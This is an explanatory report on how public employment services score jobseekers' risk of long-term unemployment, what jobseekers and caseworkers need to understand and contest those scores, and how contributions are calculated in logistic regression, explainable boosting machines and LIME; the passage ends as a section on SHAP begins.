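# Explaining jobseeker risk scores: what jobseekers need to contest them and what caseworkers need to give reasons

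## How employment services score jobseekers

A public employment service is the government agency that registers unemployed people, helps them find work and often checks that they are looking for it. Some people who register will have a job within weeks whatever the agency does, while others will still be registered a year later. No agency has the staff to counsel everyone intensively, so most sort people by how much difficulty they are likely to have finding work, which is called profiling. Many agencies now use a statistical model that calculates a risk score from a person's age, work history and other recorded details. The score is the estimated probability that the person will become long-term unemployed, or will not find work within a set time.

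The jobseeker may want to know where the score came from, whether the data behind it are right and what can be done about it. The caseworker, called a counsellor or consultant in some countries, is the agency employee who meets the jobseeker and decides or helps decide on support. The caseworker has to judge whether the score fits the jobseeker and give reasons for the decisions that follow.

### Rules, caseworkers and models

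The usual argument for profiling is that it saves money. Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019) point out in *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, a survey for the OECD, that an agency wastes money when it coaches people who would have found a job anyway.

The simplest way to sort jobseekers is by a rule. Until October 2018, the employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. Anyone can understand such a rule and check whether the agency followed it, but it may not prioritise the people least likely to find work. In Flanders, a young jobseeker was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling, but still came first because policy favoured the young.

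Rules can also become so complex that few people can follow them. *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025) describes the system in Catalonia, where the employment service applies two sets of hand-made rules to questionnaire answers and labour-market statistics. One works like a decision tree and places the jobseeker in one of fifteen groups, which determines the first programme on offer. The other adds up points to produce an employability score between 0 and 139. People chose the weights by intuition rather than calculating them from data, and past spells of unemployment do not count.

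In caseworker-based profiling, caseworkers decide how to classify jobseekers. In Germany, at the time of the OECD survey, caseworkers interviewed people for an hour at the start of their unemployment and classed them as easy or hard to place. Junquera and Kern criticise this approach because each counsellor has a private, often implicit model that nobody else can inspect. Jobseekers can still ask their caseworker to explain the classification.

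In statistical profiling, developers calculate the weights from the records of past jobseekers. A model may use dozens of details about a person where a simple rule uses one or two, but it gives the same score to any two people whose records match, however different they are in person. Desiere and colleagues are therefore only partly right to count it as an advantage that such a model considers people as individuals and not simply as members of a group.

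Many agencies mix the methods. In the Netherlands, at the time of the survey, a score determined when a jobseeker got a first interview, but a rule brought everyone in after six months, whatever their score.

### From registration to notice

Suppose Marta, a 54-year-old bookkeeper, has lost her job after nineteen years with one firm. She registers online, answers a questionnaire and names the work she wants. The agency adds information it already holds about her, such as earlier benefit claims, and a caseworker selects her occupation from a list. Each item the model uses, such as Marta's age, is called a feature. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) uses 57 features from Swiss records on the unemployment spell, previous and desired jobs, insurance payments and the region of the job search. A first kind of mistake can occur before the model calculates anything.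 If the caseworker selects "office clerk" for Marta, the model will calculate her score as if she had been an office clerk rather than a bookkeeper.

Long before Marta arrived, developers fitted the model to the files of people whose outcomes the agency already knew, so that its scores matched those outcomes as closely as possible. The Swiss study had about 864,000 such files from 2014 to 2018 alone. When Marta registers, the software applies the model to her record and returns a score of, say, 0.62. If the model is well calibrated, about 62 in every 100 people with that score become long-term unemployed, but nobody can tell from the score whether Marta will be one of them.

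Marta's group depends on whether her score reaches a threshold that the agency's management set in advance. If the threshold is 0.5, the software puts her in the high-risk group and displays that group's recommendation, perhaps intensive counselling. With a threshold of 0.65, the same score would have left her in the ordinary queue.

The caseworker can then accept the recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. The Austrian system was designed to allow overrides, but it also had a fixed rule that put everyone under 25 in the middle of three service streams, even those with a low score. In Catalonia, caseworkers changed the assigned group in 20% of cases, according to a 2017 evaluation that Junquera and Kern cite. Räz, by contrast, mentions a Polish tool under which caseworkers disengaged from a process that was effectively automated. Finally, the agency sends Marta a notice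 of its decision. Whether the notice mentions the score depends on the agency and the law.

Junquera and Kern split this chain into a profiling step and a decision step. An agency needs a prediction only if its principle for allocating support depends on something it cannot yet observe. A rule that gives courses to people under 25 requires a date of birth, while a rule that gives them to people who would otherwise be out of work in a year requires a forecast. Marta can therefore ask both why her score is 0.62 and why that score leads to intensive counselling. Explaining the model answers only the first question, because officials chose the principle and the threshold.

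### What the number predicts

Agencies predict different outcomes. Räz counts a Swiss jobseeker as long-term unemployed if they receive benefits in each of their first 12 months of unemployment. In the records from 2014 to 2018, 20% of jobseekers met this definition. Estonia's model estimates the chance of finding work within 180 days, and Sweden's estimates the chance of finding work within six months.

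These differences matter to anyone who has to explain a score. Under the Swiss definition, a person whose benefits stop in the ninth month counts as a good outcome, even if the benefits stopped because the person fell ill or gave up looking for work. In the Estonian and Swedish models, the outcome depends on work, so leaving the register without a job does not count as a success. A high score means a worse outlook if the model predicts unemployment, but a better one if it predicts work. The meaning of "long-term" also varies, with most countries in the OECD survey drawing the line at either six or twelve months. Marta learns very little from being told that she is "at 62%" unless the caseworker also says which outcome the figure refers to and over what period.

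### Where agencies use scores

The United States introduced a working system of statistical profiling in 1996 and Australia in 1998. According to later counts collected by Räz, a 2019 OECD survey covered statistical profiling in 11 countries, of which 8 used classical models such as logistic regression and 3 used machine learning or "big data" models. A 2023 review extended the list to 13 countries, and a 2024 paper added three more that used machine learning. These surveys go out of date quickly. The OECD survey listed Estonia as relying on caseworkers, but Estonia has since adopted a model. It listed Poland as using a points system, which Poland abolished in 2019.

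For most countries, then, the latest firm evidence is some years older than 2026, and the table gives its date.

| Country | How the agency profiles | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, United States, Netherlands | Statistical model | 2019, Desiere and colleagues |
| Austria | Statistical model with caseworker override; later the subject of a court case | 2019, Desiere and colleagues |
| Denmark | Statistical model combined with caseworker's judgement | 2019, Desiere and colleagues |
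| Belgium, France, New Zealand, Portugal | Machine learning, in use or in testing | 2025, Junquera and Kern, from studies of 2018 to 2023 |
| Catalonia (Spain) | Rules combined with caseworker's judgement; under review | 2025, Junquera and Kern |
| Germany, Luxembourg, Slovenia | Caseworker's judgement | 2019, Desiere and colleagues |
| Switzerland | No statistical profiling | September 2025, Räz |

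Researchers have built models for Germany, Finland and Slovakia, but a published model does not prove that an agency uses one. Trials do not always lead to adoption either, as Switzerland shows. In an experiment in 21 Swiss employment offices, published in 2007, a profiling tool had no statistically significant effect on later employment, and caseworkers did not like it. In a later trial in the canton of Fribourg, caseworkers disliked the tool and its predictions were fairly poor, yet jobseekers returned to work faster. The Swiss strategy for 2030 announces a tool for analysing people's prospects but does not make clear what form it will take.

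### Ways to explain a model

A local explanation describes why the model gave one person a particular score, such as "your age raised your score more than anything else on your record". A global explanation describes how a feature affects scores across everyone, such as "scores rise slowly with age until 50 and steeply after that". Marta needs a local explanation to check her own case. A global explanation is more useful to a caseworker deciding whether to trust the tool, or to an auditor looking for unfair treatment of a group.

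How easy either account is to give depends on the model. The structure of an interpretable model shows how each feature enters the score. Logistic regression, the standard example, adds up a weight for each feature and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the sum starts at −1.4 for everyone, which on its own corresponds to a risk of about 20%. Marta's age adds 1.2, her shrinking occupation adds 0.9 and her vocational diploma subtracts 0.2. The total is 0.5, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) converts to a probability of 0.62. The amounts added and subtracted are the contributions of her features, and nothing else enters the sum except the starting value.

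Other models, which developers call black boxes, are too complex to read in this way. A random forest, for example, averages the results of many decision trees, often hundreds. To find out why Marta got her score, an analyst needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method calculates afterwards. The method might rerun the forest many times with her details altered and show that changing her age moved the score most.

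Such a report may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what the model actually did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this objection in 2019 and also argued that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Räz accepts the objection but not quite the second claim, having found that the best black-box model performed slightly better than the best interpretable one on the Swiss data. An agency that chooses the black box for its slightly better predictions then has to explain it by other means.

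### Help, duties and checks

With Marta's score at 0.62, the agency might assign her a counsellor who has time for her, or require her to attend a course or risk losing benefits. It might also refuse her a programme because she is "too far" from work to benefit from it, as the Swedish decision rule allows. The model and the data could be the same in all three cases, but she needs a different explanation in each. If she is offered help, one sentence may be enough. If the course is compulsory, she will want to know whether the caseworker could have decided otherwise. If she is refused a programme, she needs to know which facts put her on the wrong side of the threshold, so that she can correct or dispute them. A low score can also do harm if it leaves someone who needs support to manage alone.

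France Travail, the French national employment service, is testing an algorithm that selects jobseekers for checks on whether they are really looking for work, rather than for support. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net and Radio France's investigative unit revealed the trial on July 20, 2026, using an internal document that France Travail's AI ethics committee had seen on December 10, 2025. According to the document, which Olcina (2026) quotes in *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour choisir les demandeurs d’emploi à contrôler*, the aim is to identify files that need closer examination and feed them automatically into the tool that inspectors use.

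The developers trained the algorithm on 60,000 past checks that the agency's staff had labelled "suspect" or "not suspect" (Jonniaux, 2026, *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs*). It uses 26 features. *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi* (Leclerc, 2026) lists several: time since registration, education, missed appointments, declared activities, self-employment, whether the person has a CV online and whether they are looking for work in an occupation short of staff. How the algorithm combines them is not public.

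In July, France Travail's test covered only people who had left a job by mutual agreement with their employer. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports that it involved 7,000 files. Leclerc's headline that the agency now scores every jobseeker is therefore premature. But the document describes extending the test to other groups and producing monthly lists of people to check. Recipients of the French minimum income now have to register as well, so the algorithm could eventually score more than six million people a month.

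France Travail's algorithm does not impose sanctions, and random checks and checks on chosen groups continue alongside it. But it needs a different explanation from Marta's score. Her score predicts long-term unemployment, which later records confirm or refute. The "suspect" label records an employee's past judgement, so if inspectors were harder on some people than on others, the algorithm will reproduce that difference in treatment. France Travail promises that "objective criteria" will remove preconceptions, which is hard to reconcile with labels based on employees' judgements. A person selected for a check also needs to know which duty the agency thinks they have neglected and on what evidence, and no list of features contains this. Having no CV online may make someone resemble people whom inspectors once found suspect, but it does not show that this person has stopped looking for work.

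The agency is under pressure to check more people, with a target of 1.5 million checks in 2027 and no extra staff. It made 523,400 checks in 2023, according to France Travail's *Bilan du contrôle de la recherche d’emploi en 2023* (2024), and 83% of them either confirmed that the person was looking for work or, in the agency's phrase, got the search moving again. Press figures for 2025 conflict, with 730,000 in Leclerc's article and 944,000 in Olcina's. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) examines a second internal document, which describes how the agency hopes to reach its target. A generative AI tool similar to ChatGPT would read the file of each person selected and give the inspector a summary with "points of attention" to help prepare the conclusions of the check.

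## What jobseekers and caseworkers ask about a score

Few researchers have asked jobseekers or caseworkers what they want to know about a score. Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang (2024), in *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services*, searched five databases for qualitative research on how profiling affects the two groups and found nine empirical studies, all of European tools. Four small studies, from Austria, Germany, Slovenia and Estonia, come closest to showing what either group wants to know. None of the four followed a jobseeker who received a real score and then did or did not get support because of it.

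### Questions about the Austrian algorithm

The Austrian employment service, AMS, piloted a profiling algorithm in 2018 but never put it into regular use. It would have scored each jobseeker using their age, education, nationality and other details, based on how long similar people had taken to find work, and shown the caseworker a short-term and a long-term score. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in German, 12 about this algorithm and 12 about a wristband that raises an alarm when an elderly wearer falls. The wristband interviews help separate the questions people ask about employment scores from those they ask about any new technology.

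The researchers recruited the 12 people for the interviews about employment through Job-TransFair, an employment agency in Vienna. Six were caseworkers, five were jobseekers and one was a cleaner. All six caseworkers had been jobseekers themselves.

Each participant imagined voting in a small citizens' referendum on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they had half an hour to question the interviewer, who answered aloud from prepared material. They had only a short description for the first 15 minutes, after which they could also consult a list of questions that other researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. The table shows how often they asked about some of the main topics.

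| Topic | Questions about the employment algorithm | Questions about the wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Which features it considers, and why | 28 | 3 |
| Its effect on relations between people | 13 | 1 |
| How the organisation would introduce it | 13 | 6 |
| What it is for | 12 | 6 |
| How it fits into existing structures | 9 | 19 |
| How developers built it | 8 | 1 |
| What functions it has | 4 | 30 |
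| How to operate it | 1 | 30 |

People wanted to know which features the algorithm used, how much each one counted and why it was included. Most of these questions came in the first 15 minutes, before anyone had seen the list of features. Almost nobody asked how to operate the algorithm, although people did ask how to charge the wristband and whether it was waterproof. Marta could not learn from a list of features, or from a contribution such as the 1.2 for her age, why the agency thought it right to use age at all.

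The questions about relations between people mostly concerned the meeting between caseworker and jobseeker. One caseworker said that some people open up only after the second, third or fourth conversation, and wanted to be sure the algorithm would allow for this. Another asked whether the agency's employees would have to perform better. A jobseeker suspected that the system served the agency's interest and not theirs. A breakdown of the score would not settle that doubt, which concerns the agency's motives, so someone at the agency has to answer it.

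Schmude and colleagues used all 24 interviews to compile a question bank for people with little technical knowledge. Its main additions to the developers' list are questions about why an organisation introduces a system and how people use it in practice. Technical questions, for example about output or errors, are still the largest group, with 187, against 89 on use, 69 on context and purpose and 43 on data. But participants asked many of the technical questions only after seeing the developers' list, and some repeated it word for word, so the total probably overstates how much people wanted such detail. Participants did ask about mistakes and limitations unprompted, but nobody asked how reliable the predictions were before seeing the list, so jobseekers may not ask about accuracy unless the agency raises it first.

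Participants were deciding whether Austria should adopt the algorithm in general, so none of them had a score of their own. This probably explains why only six questions, across both systems, were about how the system would handle a particular case. Marta, who has a score of 0.62, would presumably start by asking about her own case. The figures compare the two systems, not jobseekers with caseworkers, so they do not show which group asked more about features. The researchers identify who asked the questions for only a few topics. Caseworkers, for example, asked most of the questions about the system's development and compared the answers with their own experience of software contractors. Five people voted for the algorithm, six voted against it and one abstained, with jobseekers and caseworkers on both sides.

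Explaining by letting people ask whatever they like also has a weakness. Several participants felt they were missing something but could not say what. Across both systems, four people rated their understanding higher after the half-hour of answers and six rated it lower, perhaps because they now saw how much they did not know. One jobseeker had trouble with the word "trained". Another wanted to know first whether the interviewer would have voted yes. A caseworker who only asks "Any questions?" at the end of a meeting is unlikely to find out what these people need. A short printed list of typical questions might help.

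### What jobseekers want from an assessment

*Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an October 2021 workshop with thirteen jobseekers in Berlin, who talked about being assessed themselves, though they had no scores either. They were migrants aged 27 to 57, most with refugee status, taking an 18-month course to enter the German labour market. They reviewed a translated version of the Dutch Work Profiler, which calculates a jobseeker's chances from an online questionnaire, and discussed what they expected from an employment service.

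Most participants had no objection to profiling as long as it gave them orientation and was not used to refuse them support or pressure them. One said that low chances would make them want to give up. Another said that a negative assessment would help them learn from their mistakes. That reaction makes sense after a poor test result, and most of the group assumed that profiling would resemble the psychological and skills tests they had taken before. But Marta's score of 0.62 is high mainly because of her age and her shrinking occupation, which are not mistakes she could learn from. Before going through any contributions, her caseworker would have to tell her that the score is a forecast based on other people's records, not a grade of her ability or effort.

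Participants also worried about what a computer would leave out. One said a computer could register that an applicant writes well, but not the personality that makes an employer want to hire someone for a service job. The caseworker could address this concern by telling Marta what the model has no information about, such as how she comes across in an interview, and then asking her about it. A list of the features the model used would not address it. The caseworker's manner also mattered. One participant was ready to accept praise or criticism from a caseworker who was respectful and thorough.

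All 13 participants spoke German at an upper-intermediate level or better, because the researchers needed a common language, but they still had trouble with official websites and terms. They liked meetings because they could see gestures and facial expressions, and e-mail because it gave them time to translate. The workshop left out people who had only just started to learn German, and a purely spoken explanation would be even less useful to them.

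Scott and colleagues recommend giving jobseekers detailed information they can act on instead of a single opaque score. They say this information should be free of bureaucratic language and help people notice when the agency is treating them arbitrarily, and that it might include visualisations. The participants did not try out any such output.

A pilot in Slovenia is a reason to be careful with the visualisations. *Report on collected data during pilot including benchmarking* (Hansen, Pultz and Müller, 2023) describes how jobseekers and caseworkers tried out a labour-market website at the employment offices in Ljubljana and Ptuj in September 2022 and March 2023. The report gives a total of 45 participants, but its breakdown lists only 32 jobseekers and 11 caseworkers. One function used a few personal details to draw a graph of the person's probability of leaving unemployment. This study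 comes closer than any of the others to showing jobseekers their own scores, but the website had faults and no jobseeker had used it in an actual job search.

Many jobseekers could not read the graph. They did not know what the axes or lines stood for, and one did not understand the details they had just entered. For the second round, the developers simplified the graph and added a written interpretation, but jobseekers still had difficulty. About as many found the information meaningful as found it irrelevant to their situation. One was delighted by a 90% chance of finding work within two months and guessed that people with longer forecasts would find theirs demotivating. Another thought a long forecast would be a useful signal to look for a different kind of work instead of wasting time.

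Jobseekers also wanted to compare their prospects in different occupations. Hansen and colleagues suggest letting them change one detail at a time, such as adding a training course, and see how the estimate changes. But a better estimate would not prove that the course had improved anyone's chances.

### What caseworkers want in a meeting

Caseworkers in Estonia already use scores from OTT (from the Estonian for "decision support"), a tool the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund introduced in 2020. OTT uses a random forest and 60 details about a person to forecast their chance of finding work within 180 days, and it shows the caseworker which factors raise or lower that chance.

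Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining It Your Way*, spent a day at the University of Tartu with five of the tool's users, all women from the same department with three to five years' experience. The users described a typical working day, listed problems with their software and then designed a better screen on paper.

Their questions fell into three groups:

- **Reasons for the prediction:** why a client had a low or a high chance, why the top ten factors were relevant and how a factor affected finding a job.
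- **Improvement:** how the client could improve the prediction, and in which area the client had the greatest potential.
- **The tool in general:** how OTT works and how to interpret its output.

Weitz and colleagues recommend explaining the tool in general during training and the individual prediction during the meeting with the client.

The participants already had the factors on their screens. Yet when the researchers divided them into two groups, both chose to work on the same problem, which was that users do not know how to interpret what OTT shows. Displaying each factor's contribution therefore does not give caseworkers an explanation they can use. The display may show that a client's place of residence counts against them, but the caseworker still has to work out what living there has to do with finding a job.

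Before meeting the Berlin jobseekers, Scott and colleagues held an online workshop with researchers, developers and officials. Participants thought it was difficult for caseworkers to judge a score without knowing its basis. They preferred the Dutch tool, which gives a separate score for each risk factor, to the Austrian one, which gave a single score with very little explanation.

The Estonian caseworkers had few doubts about OTT's accuracy. Its predictions mostly agreed with their own, and they trusted its developers. But they rarely mentioned its output to clients. One said she would not use a prediction in a meeting if she could not explain the reasons for it, because that would make a bad impression. The caseworkers also feared that relying on the tool might damage clients' trust in them.

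Both groups independently asked for text, saying they already had plenty of graphs and worked faster with words. The text should appear only when the caseworker clicks on a factor. A second click should copy it into the client's action plan, along with a suggested next step. Participants said a caseworker sees six to eight clients a day, writes a plan with each of them and sends it out after the meeting, so even small time savings matter.

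They also wrote sample texts. According to one, the client has no driving licence and lives in a rural area, where lacking a licence statistically lowers the chance of finding a job. Another explains that fewer workplaces are within the client's reach. The developers could check the statistical statement against the model and its data. The explanation about workplaces is very probably true, but it comes from a caseworker's knowledge of rural Estonia, not from the random forest. Presenting both as OTT's reasons would wrongly attribute the caseworker's reasoning to the model.

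Finally, the caseworkers wanted to add information about a client when OTT had missed something, but OTT gave them no way to do so.

Five people from one department cannot represent all Estonian caseworkers, let alone those in countries where people are less used to digital government. No jobseeker attended, so the workshop's findings about clients' needs reflect only the caseworkers' views. The designs were still on paper when the workshop ended, and nobody had tried them in a meeting.

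More recent interviews in Germany concern a tool that recommends jobs. For *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*, Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025) showed caseworkers two invented careers, each with a prototype's top five job recommendations. The caseworkers thought it important to explain where the suggestions came from, so that they would not seem arbitrary. They also wanted jobseekers to be told clearly that the suggestions were not binding, because some might otherwise take them as orders and others might dismiss them as irrelevant. In an experiment by Dietz and colleagues, which Bauer and colleagues summarise, German caseworkers also strongly preferred systems with comprehensible, non-binding output that clearly saved time. These findings apply only partly to risk scores, because a jobseeker can turn down a recommended job but not a score.

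### Where the two sides agree and conflict

Jobseekers and caseworkers want many of the same things. Both want to know, in plain words, which facts affected the score and what the jobseeker could do about it. They also want a way to correct errors. In the Austrian interviews, a caseworker asked about the options for correction, and a jobseeker asked whether there was a right of appeal.

Jobseekers may nevertheless find a risk score too high when their caseworkers find it too low. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by van den Berg and colleagues in which jobseekers, on average, rated their chances of finding work higher than an algorithm's estimate, while caseworkers rated them lower. If Marta asks why her risk is so high, she would need to know which factors raised it. Her caseworker may be wondering why it is not higher, and would need to know which factors lowered it.

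They may also disagree about whether Marta should see the number at all. The Austrian jobseeker who asked about appeals also wanted the results of any analysis. In Slovenia, a caseworker considering a forecast of 290 days concluded that she might not show it to her clients. Another expected trouble from short forecasts too, because people still unemployed after 30 days would complain that the agency had promised them a job by then. Others were happy for clients to look up the estimate at home. The project team had also debated whether to open the function to both clients and caseworkers, only caseworkers, or nobody.

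Some agencies have chosen to withhold information from jobseekers. In the Netherlands, jobseekers fill in the questionnaire but only caseworkers see the result, according to Sirman-Winkler and colleagues. Scott and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that in Poland jobseekers' knowledge of how the profiling worked was considered an obstacle to running it efficiently.

The fear of discouraging people is reasonable, but the Berlin participants reacted so differently to the idea of a low score that a caseworker cannot assume it will discourage everyone. Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct, because Marta cannot report that her file wrongly describes her as an office clerk if she never learns that it does. She can check the facts behind the score even if she would rather not hear the number, so worry about her morale is no reason to withhold them.

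Full disclosure is harder to reconcile with a short meeting. OTT uses 60 details, and any of them could be wrong, so a jobseeker who wants to check the record needs to see them all. A caseworker with eight clients that day needs an explanation of two or three sentences. In Austria, some offices had only ten minutes for a counselling conversation, according to research that Scott and colleagues cite. An agency could send the full list before the meeting and keep the conversation for the facts that mattered most. This would also give people time to translate the list. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that policy texts leave open whether an explanation should come before or after the decision.

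Copying the caseworker's text into the action plan would save time, but the client can misread it. One of the Estonian sample texts describes a 19-year-old client as being "in the red zone" because of age and a lack of work experience. A caseworker would read this as shorthand for a poor forecast, but the client may take it as a verdict, based partly on an age they can't change. A text for the action plan would have to leave out the shorthand and say what the client and the agency will do about the lack of experience.

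Caseworkers and jobseekers also use explanations for different purposes. A caseworker who wants to make a good impression on a client will want an explanation that sounds convincing, while a jobseeker who doubts the score needs one that shows where the score is weak. If an explanation reads well but misrepresents how the model produced the score, the caseworker may not notice, and the jobseeker may dispute a fact that hardly affected the score.

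The table compares what jobseekers and caseworkers need. None of the studies measured the consequences of a wrong explanation, so the last row is an inference from how each group would use the explanation.

| | Jobseeker | Caseworker | Do the needs coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which facts about me counted, are they right, what is the score for and what can I do? | Why did this client get this score, what could the client improve and how does the tool work? | Mostly. Both want reasons and a next step, but the caseworker also needs to understand the tool well enough to use it every day. |
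| Purpose | To check the score, dispute it or act on it | To judge the score, choose support and give the client reasons | They conflict when a convincing text hides a weakness in the score. |
| Moment | Before the meeting, to check the data, and afterwards, to reread or dispute the result | During the meeting, after general training on the tool | They conflict, unless the agency explains the score more than once. |
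| Form | Plain language, both spoken and written, with a chance to ask questions | Short text that opens on a click and can go into the action plan | They coincide on plain words and conflict when internal shorthand reaches the jobseeker. |
| Detail | Every recorded fact that the model used, with the most important ones marked | The few factors that mattered most | They conflict, because full disclosure does not fit into a short meeting. |
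| Cost of a wrong explanation | Disputing the wrong fact, spending months on a change that does not help, or giving up | Choosing unsuitable support, giving reasons that do not hold up and losing the client's trust | Both need it to be faithful, but the jobseeker bears the heavier loss. |

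## Calculating why one person got their score

Marta's score of 0.62 came from a sum, so the agency could read the reasons for it directly from the calculation. With a random forest or a neural network, the reasons an agency gives depend partly on how its developers set up the post-hoc explanation method.

### Adding up Nadia's score

Nadia is a fictional jobseeker aged 52. Her insured income, the former salary on which her benefits depend, was 6,800 francs a month. Her file contains the entry "no written German", and she has experience in the jobs she is looking for. Everyone whose risk score reaches the agency's threshold of 30% must attend a programme. The Swiss records that Räz used contain all four of Nadia's features, but the amounts in this example are fictional.

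The model calculates in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are negative for risks below 50% and positive for risks above it, and they have no upper or lower limit. A model can therefore add up any number of contributions without producing a risk below 0% or above 100%. The same two formulas produced Marta's score:

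log-odds = intercept + sum of the contributions of all features

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The intercept is the starting value, which was −1.4 in Marta's case. The table adds Nadia's contributions to it one by one.

| Item | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.50 | −1.50 | 18% |
| Age 52 | +0.60 | −0.90 | 29% |
| Insured income of 6,800 francs | +0.20 | −0.70 | 33% |
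| "No written German" on file | +0.40 | −0.30 | 43% |
| Experience in the jobs sought | −0.30 | −0.60 | 35% |

A risk of 30% corresponds to log-odds of −0.85, so Nadia's total of −0.60 is 0.25 above the threshold. Without the 0.40 for the language entry, her total would be −1.00 and her risk 27%, so she would not have to attend the programme if that entry were wrong. Without the 0.20 for her income, her risk would still be 31%.

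In logistic regression, a number such as age contributes a fixed weight multiplied by its difference from a reference value. Nadia is 52, so her 0.60 could come from a reference age of 40 and a weight of 0.05 per year (12 × 0.05). Each extra year would add another 0.05, whether the person is 25 or 60.

### Why percentage points do not add up

In the table, the language entry raises the risk from 33% to 43%. If it came directly after the intercept, it would raise the risk from 18% to 25%. The contribution is 0.40 both times, but adding 0.40 changes the risk most when the risk is near 50%, and less when it is close to 0% or 100%. The effect on the odds is the same wherever the entry comes in the table, because adding 0.40 always multiplies them by e^0.40, or about 1.5.

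If a caseworker tells Nadia that the entry "added ten points", that figure therefore depends on the order of the rows. The caseworker could correctly say that her risk is 35% with the entry and 27% without it, if everything else stays the same. But differences calculated this way do not add up to the full increase in her risk. Removing each of the four contributions separately, with the other three left in place, gives changes that total 18 percentage points, while Nadia's risk is only 17 points above the starting value.

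### The reference behind a contribution

Nadia's contributions are measured against a reference record for a 40-year-old with an insured income of 6,000 francs, written German and no experience in the jobs sought. That person's contributions are all zero, and their risk is the 18% in the first row. The developers could have chosen a different reference without changing anyone's score.

Many programs compare each person with the average jobseeker instead. Suppose a quarter of all jobseekers have no written German. The entry "no written German" then contributes +0.30, having written German contributes −0.10, and the intercept rises from −1.50 to −1.40, so Nadia's total is still −0.60. Correcting the entry would lower her total by 0.40, because its contribution would go from +0.30 to −0.10. She would underestimate this change if she assumed that her total would fall by 0.30, the contribution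 shown.

The choice of reference can also hide a fact that helps Nadia. If nearly everyone has experience in the jobs they are looking for, her experience contributes almost nothing when she is compared with the average, but −0.30 when she is compared with an inexperienced person. An explanation should therefore name its reference. For example, it should say "Your age raised your risk compared with a 40-year-old" instead of "age: +0.60", so that Nadia can understand and question it.

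### Curves and pairs

An explainable boosting machine also adds up a contribution from each feature, but it uses a curve for each numeric feature instead of a straight line. During training, the software repeatedly goes through the features one at a time. On each turn, it fits a very small decision tree that uses only that feature and slightly reduces the remaining error. It then adds up all the trees for each feature to get that feature's curve. The contribution of Nadia's age is the height of the age curve at 52.

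The income curve from the Swiss data shows why this is useful. The risk of long-term unemployment rises with insured income up to about 4,000 francs, falls between 4,000 and 6,000, and rises again above 6,000. A single straight line can only go up or down, so a logistic regression cannot fit this pattern unless its developers first divide income into bands.

Räz's first version of this curve jumped up and down, with a large drop and a spike among the lowest incomes. Income could therefore contribute quite differently to the scores of two people who earned almost the same. An expert in the field judged such jumps to be artefacts, probably because the model had picked up chance patterns in the training data. Räz replaced the jagged curves with smooth ones, which made the predictions slightly worse overall and noticeably worse in one of the four years. If the agency had kept the spike, it could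 have reported exactly how much it changed a person's score, but it could not have given a good reason for the change.

Räz thinks the remaining bends in the curves for age and for months of previous insurance contributions very probably reflect the rules on who can claim benefits and for how long, rather than the labour market. The Swiss outcome depends on whether a person receives benefits for 12 months, so a factor can have a large effect on their score because of their entitlement, not because employers are reluctant to hire them.

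Explainable boosting machines can also include pair terms, which depend on two features together:

log-odds = intercept + sum of single contributions + sum of pair contributions

Suppose the model subtracted another 0.10 for people over 50 who have experience in the jobs they want. Nadia's total would be −0.70 and her risk 33%. The −0.10 comes from her age and experience together, so it needs its own line.

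The full Swiss model has 57 single features and 30 pair terms. Räz's fictional explanation for one person shows only the intercept and the 15 largest contributions. A jobseeker who adds up these 16 numbers will usually not get the score, because the score also includes the smaller contributions. Adding a line for the sum of those contributions would make the total match.

### How LIME works

The Swedish employment service uses a neural network, which has no separate curve for each feature. The agency trained it on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years (Berman, 2024, *Too Far Away from the Job Market*). The network uses 26 variables about the jobseeker as well as figures for their postal area, such as unemployment and education levels. It estimates the probabilities of 14 future employment statuses, and the system adds two of these probabilities to get the person's chance of having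 a job within six months.

The agency uses LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to find out which facts mattered to that estimate. The method has five steps:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the person's record, for example with a different age or level of education.
2. It runs the neural network on every copy and stores the results.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the real record.
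4. It fits a simple additive model to the weighted copies, so that this model roughly matches the network for people like this one.
5. It reads the contributions from the simple model.

In Berman's example, the network predicts a 20% chance of finding a job, and LIME calculates contributions of +0.4% from age and −0.3% from education. Both contributions come from the simple model. If the network behaves in a complicated way for records similar to this person's, the simple model may match it badly, and the caseworker cannot tell this from the list of factors.

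The result can also vary between runs, because the software creates the copies at random. Two factors with nearly equal contributions may change places. Berman cites work by Amparore and colleagues, who found that LIME can produce different explanations for the same prediction. Swedish caseworkers see the top ten factors, so a small change can push one off the list. Developers can reduce this variation by drawing many more copies, whereas making the software draw the same copies every time only hides it. Developers still have to decide how close a copy must be to count as similar, and a different decision can produce a different ranking.

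LIME explains only part of the Swedish recommendation. The system combines the estimated chance of finding work with the length of the current spell of unemployment, using thresholds that the agency sets. It always lists the length of unemployment first and uses LIME to rank the other factors. A jobseeker who has been out of work for years may therefore see the length of unemployment listed first although, as Berman points out, its effect on the decision shrinks as the spell gets longer.

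### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between a person's score and a starting score among the features. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

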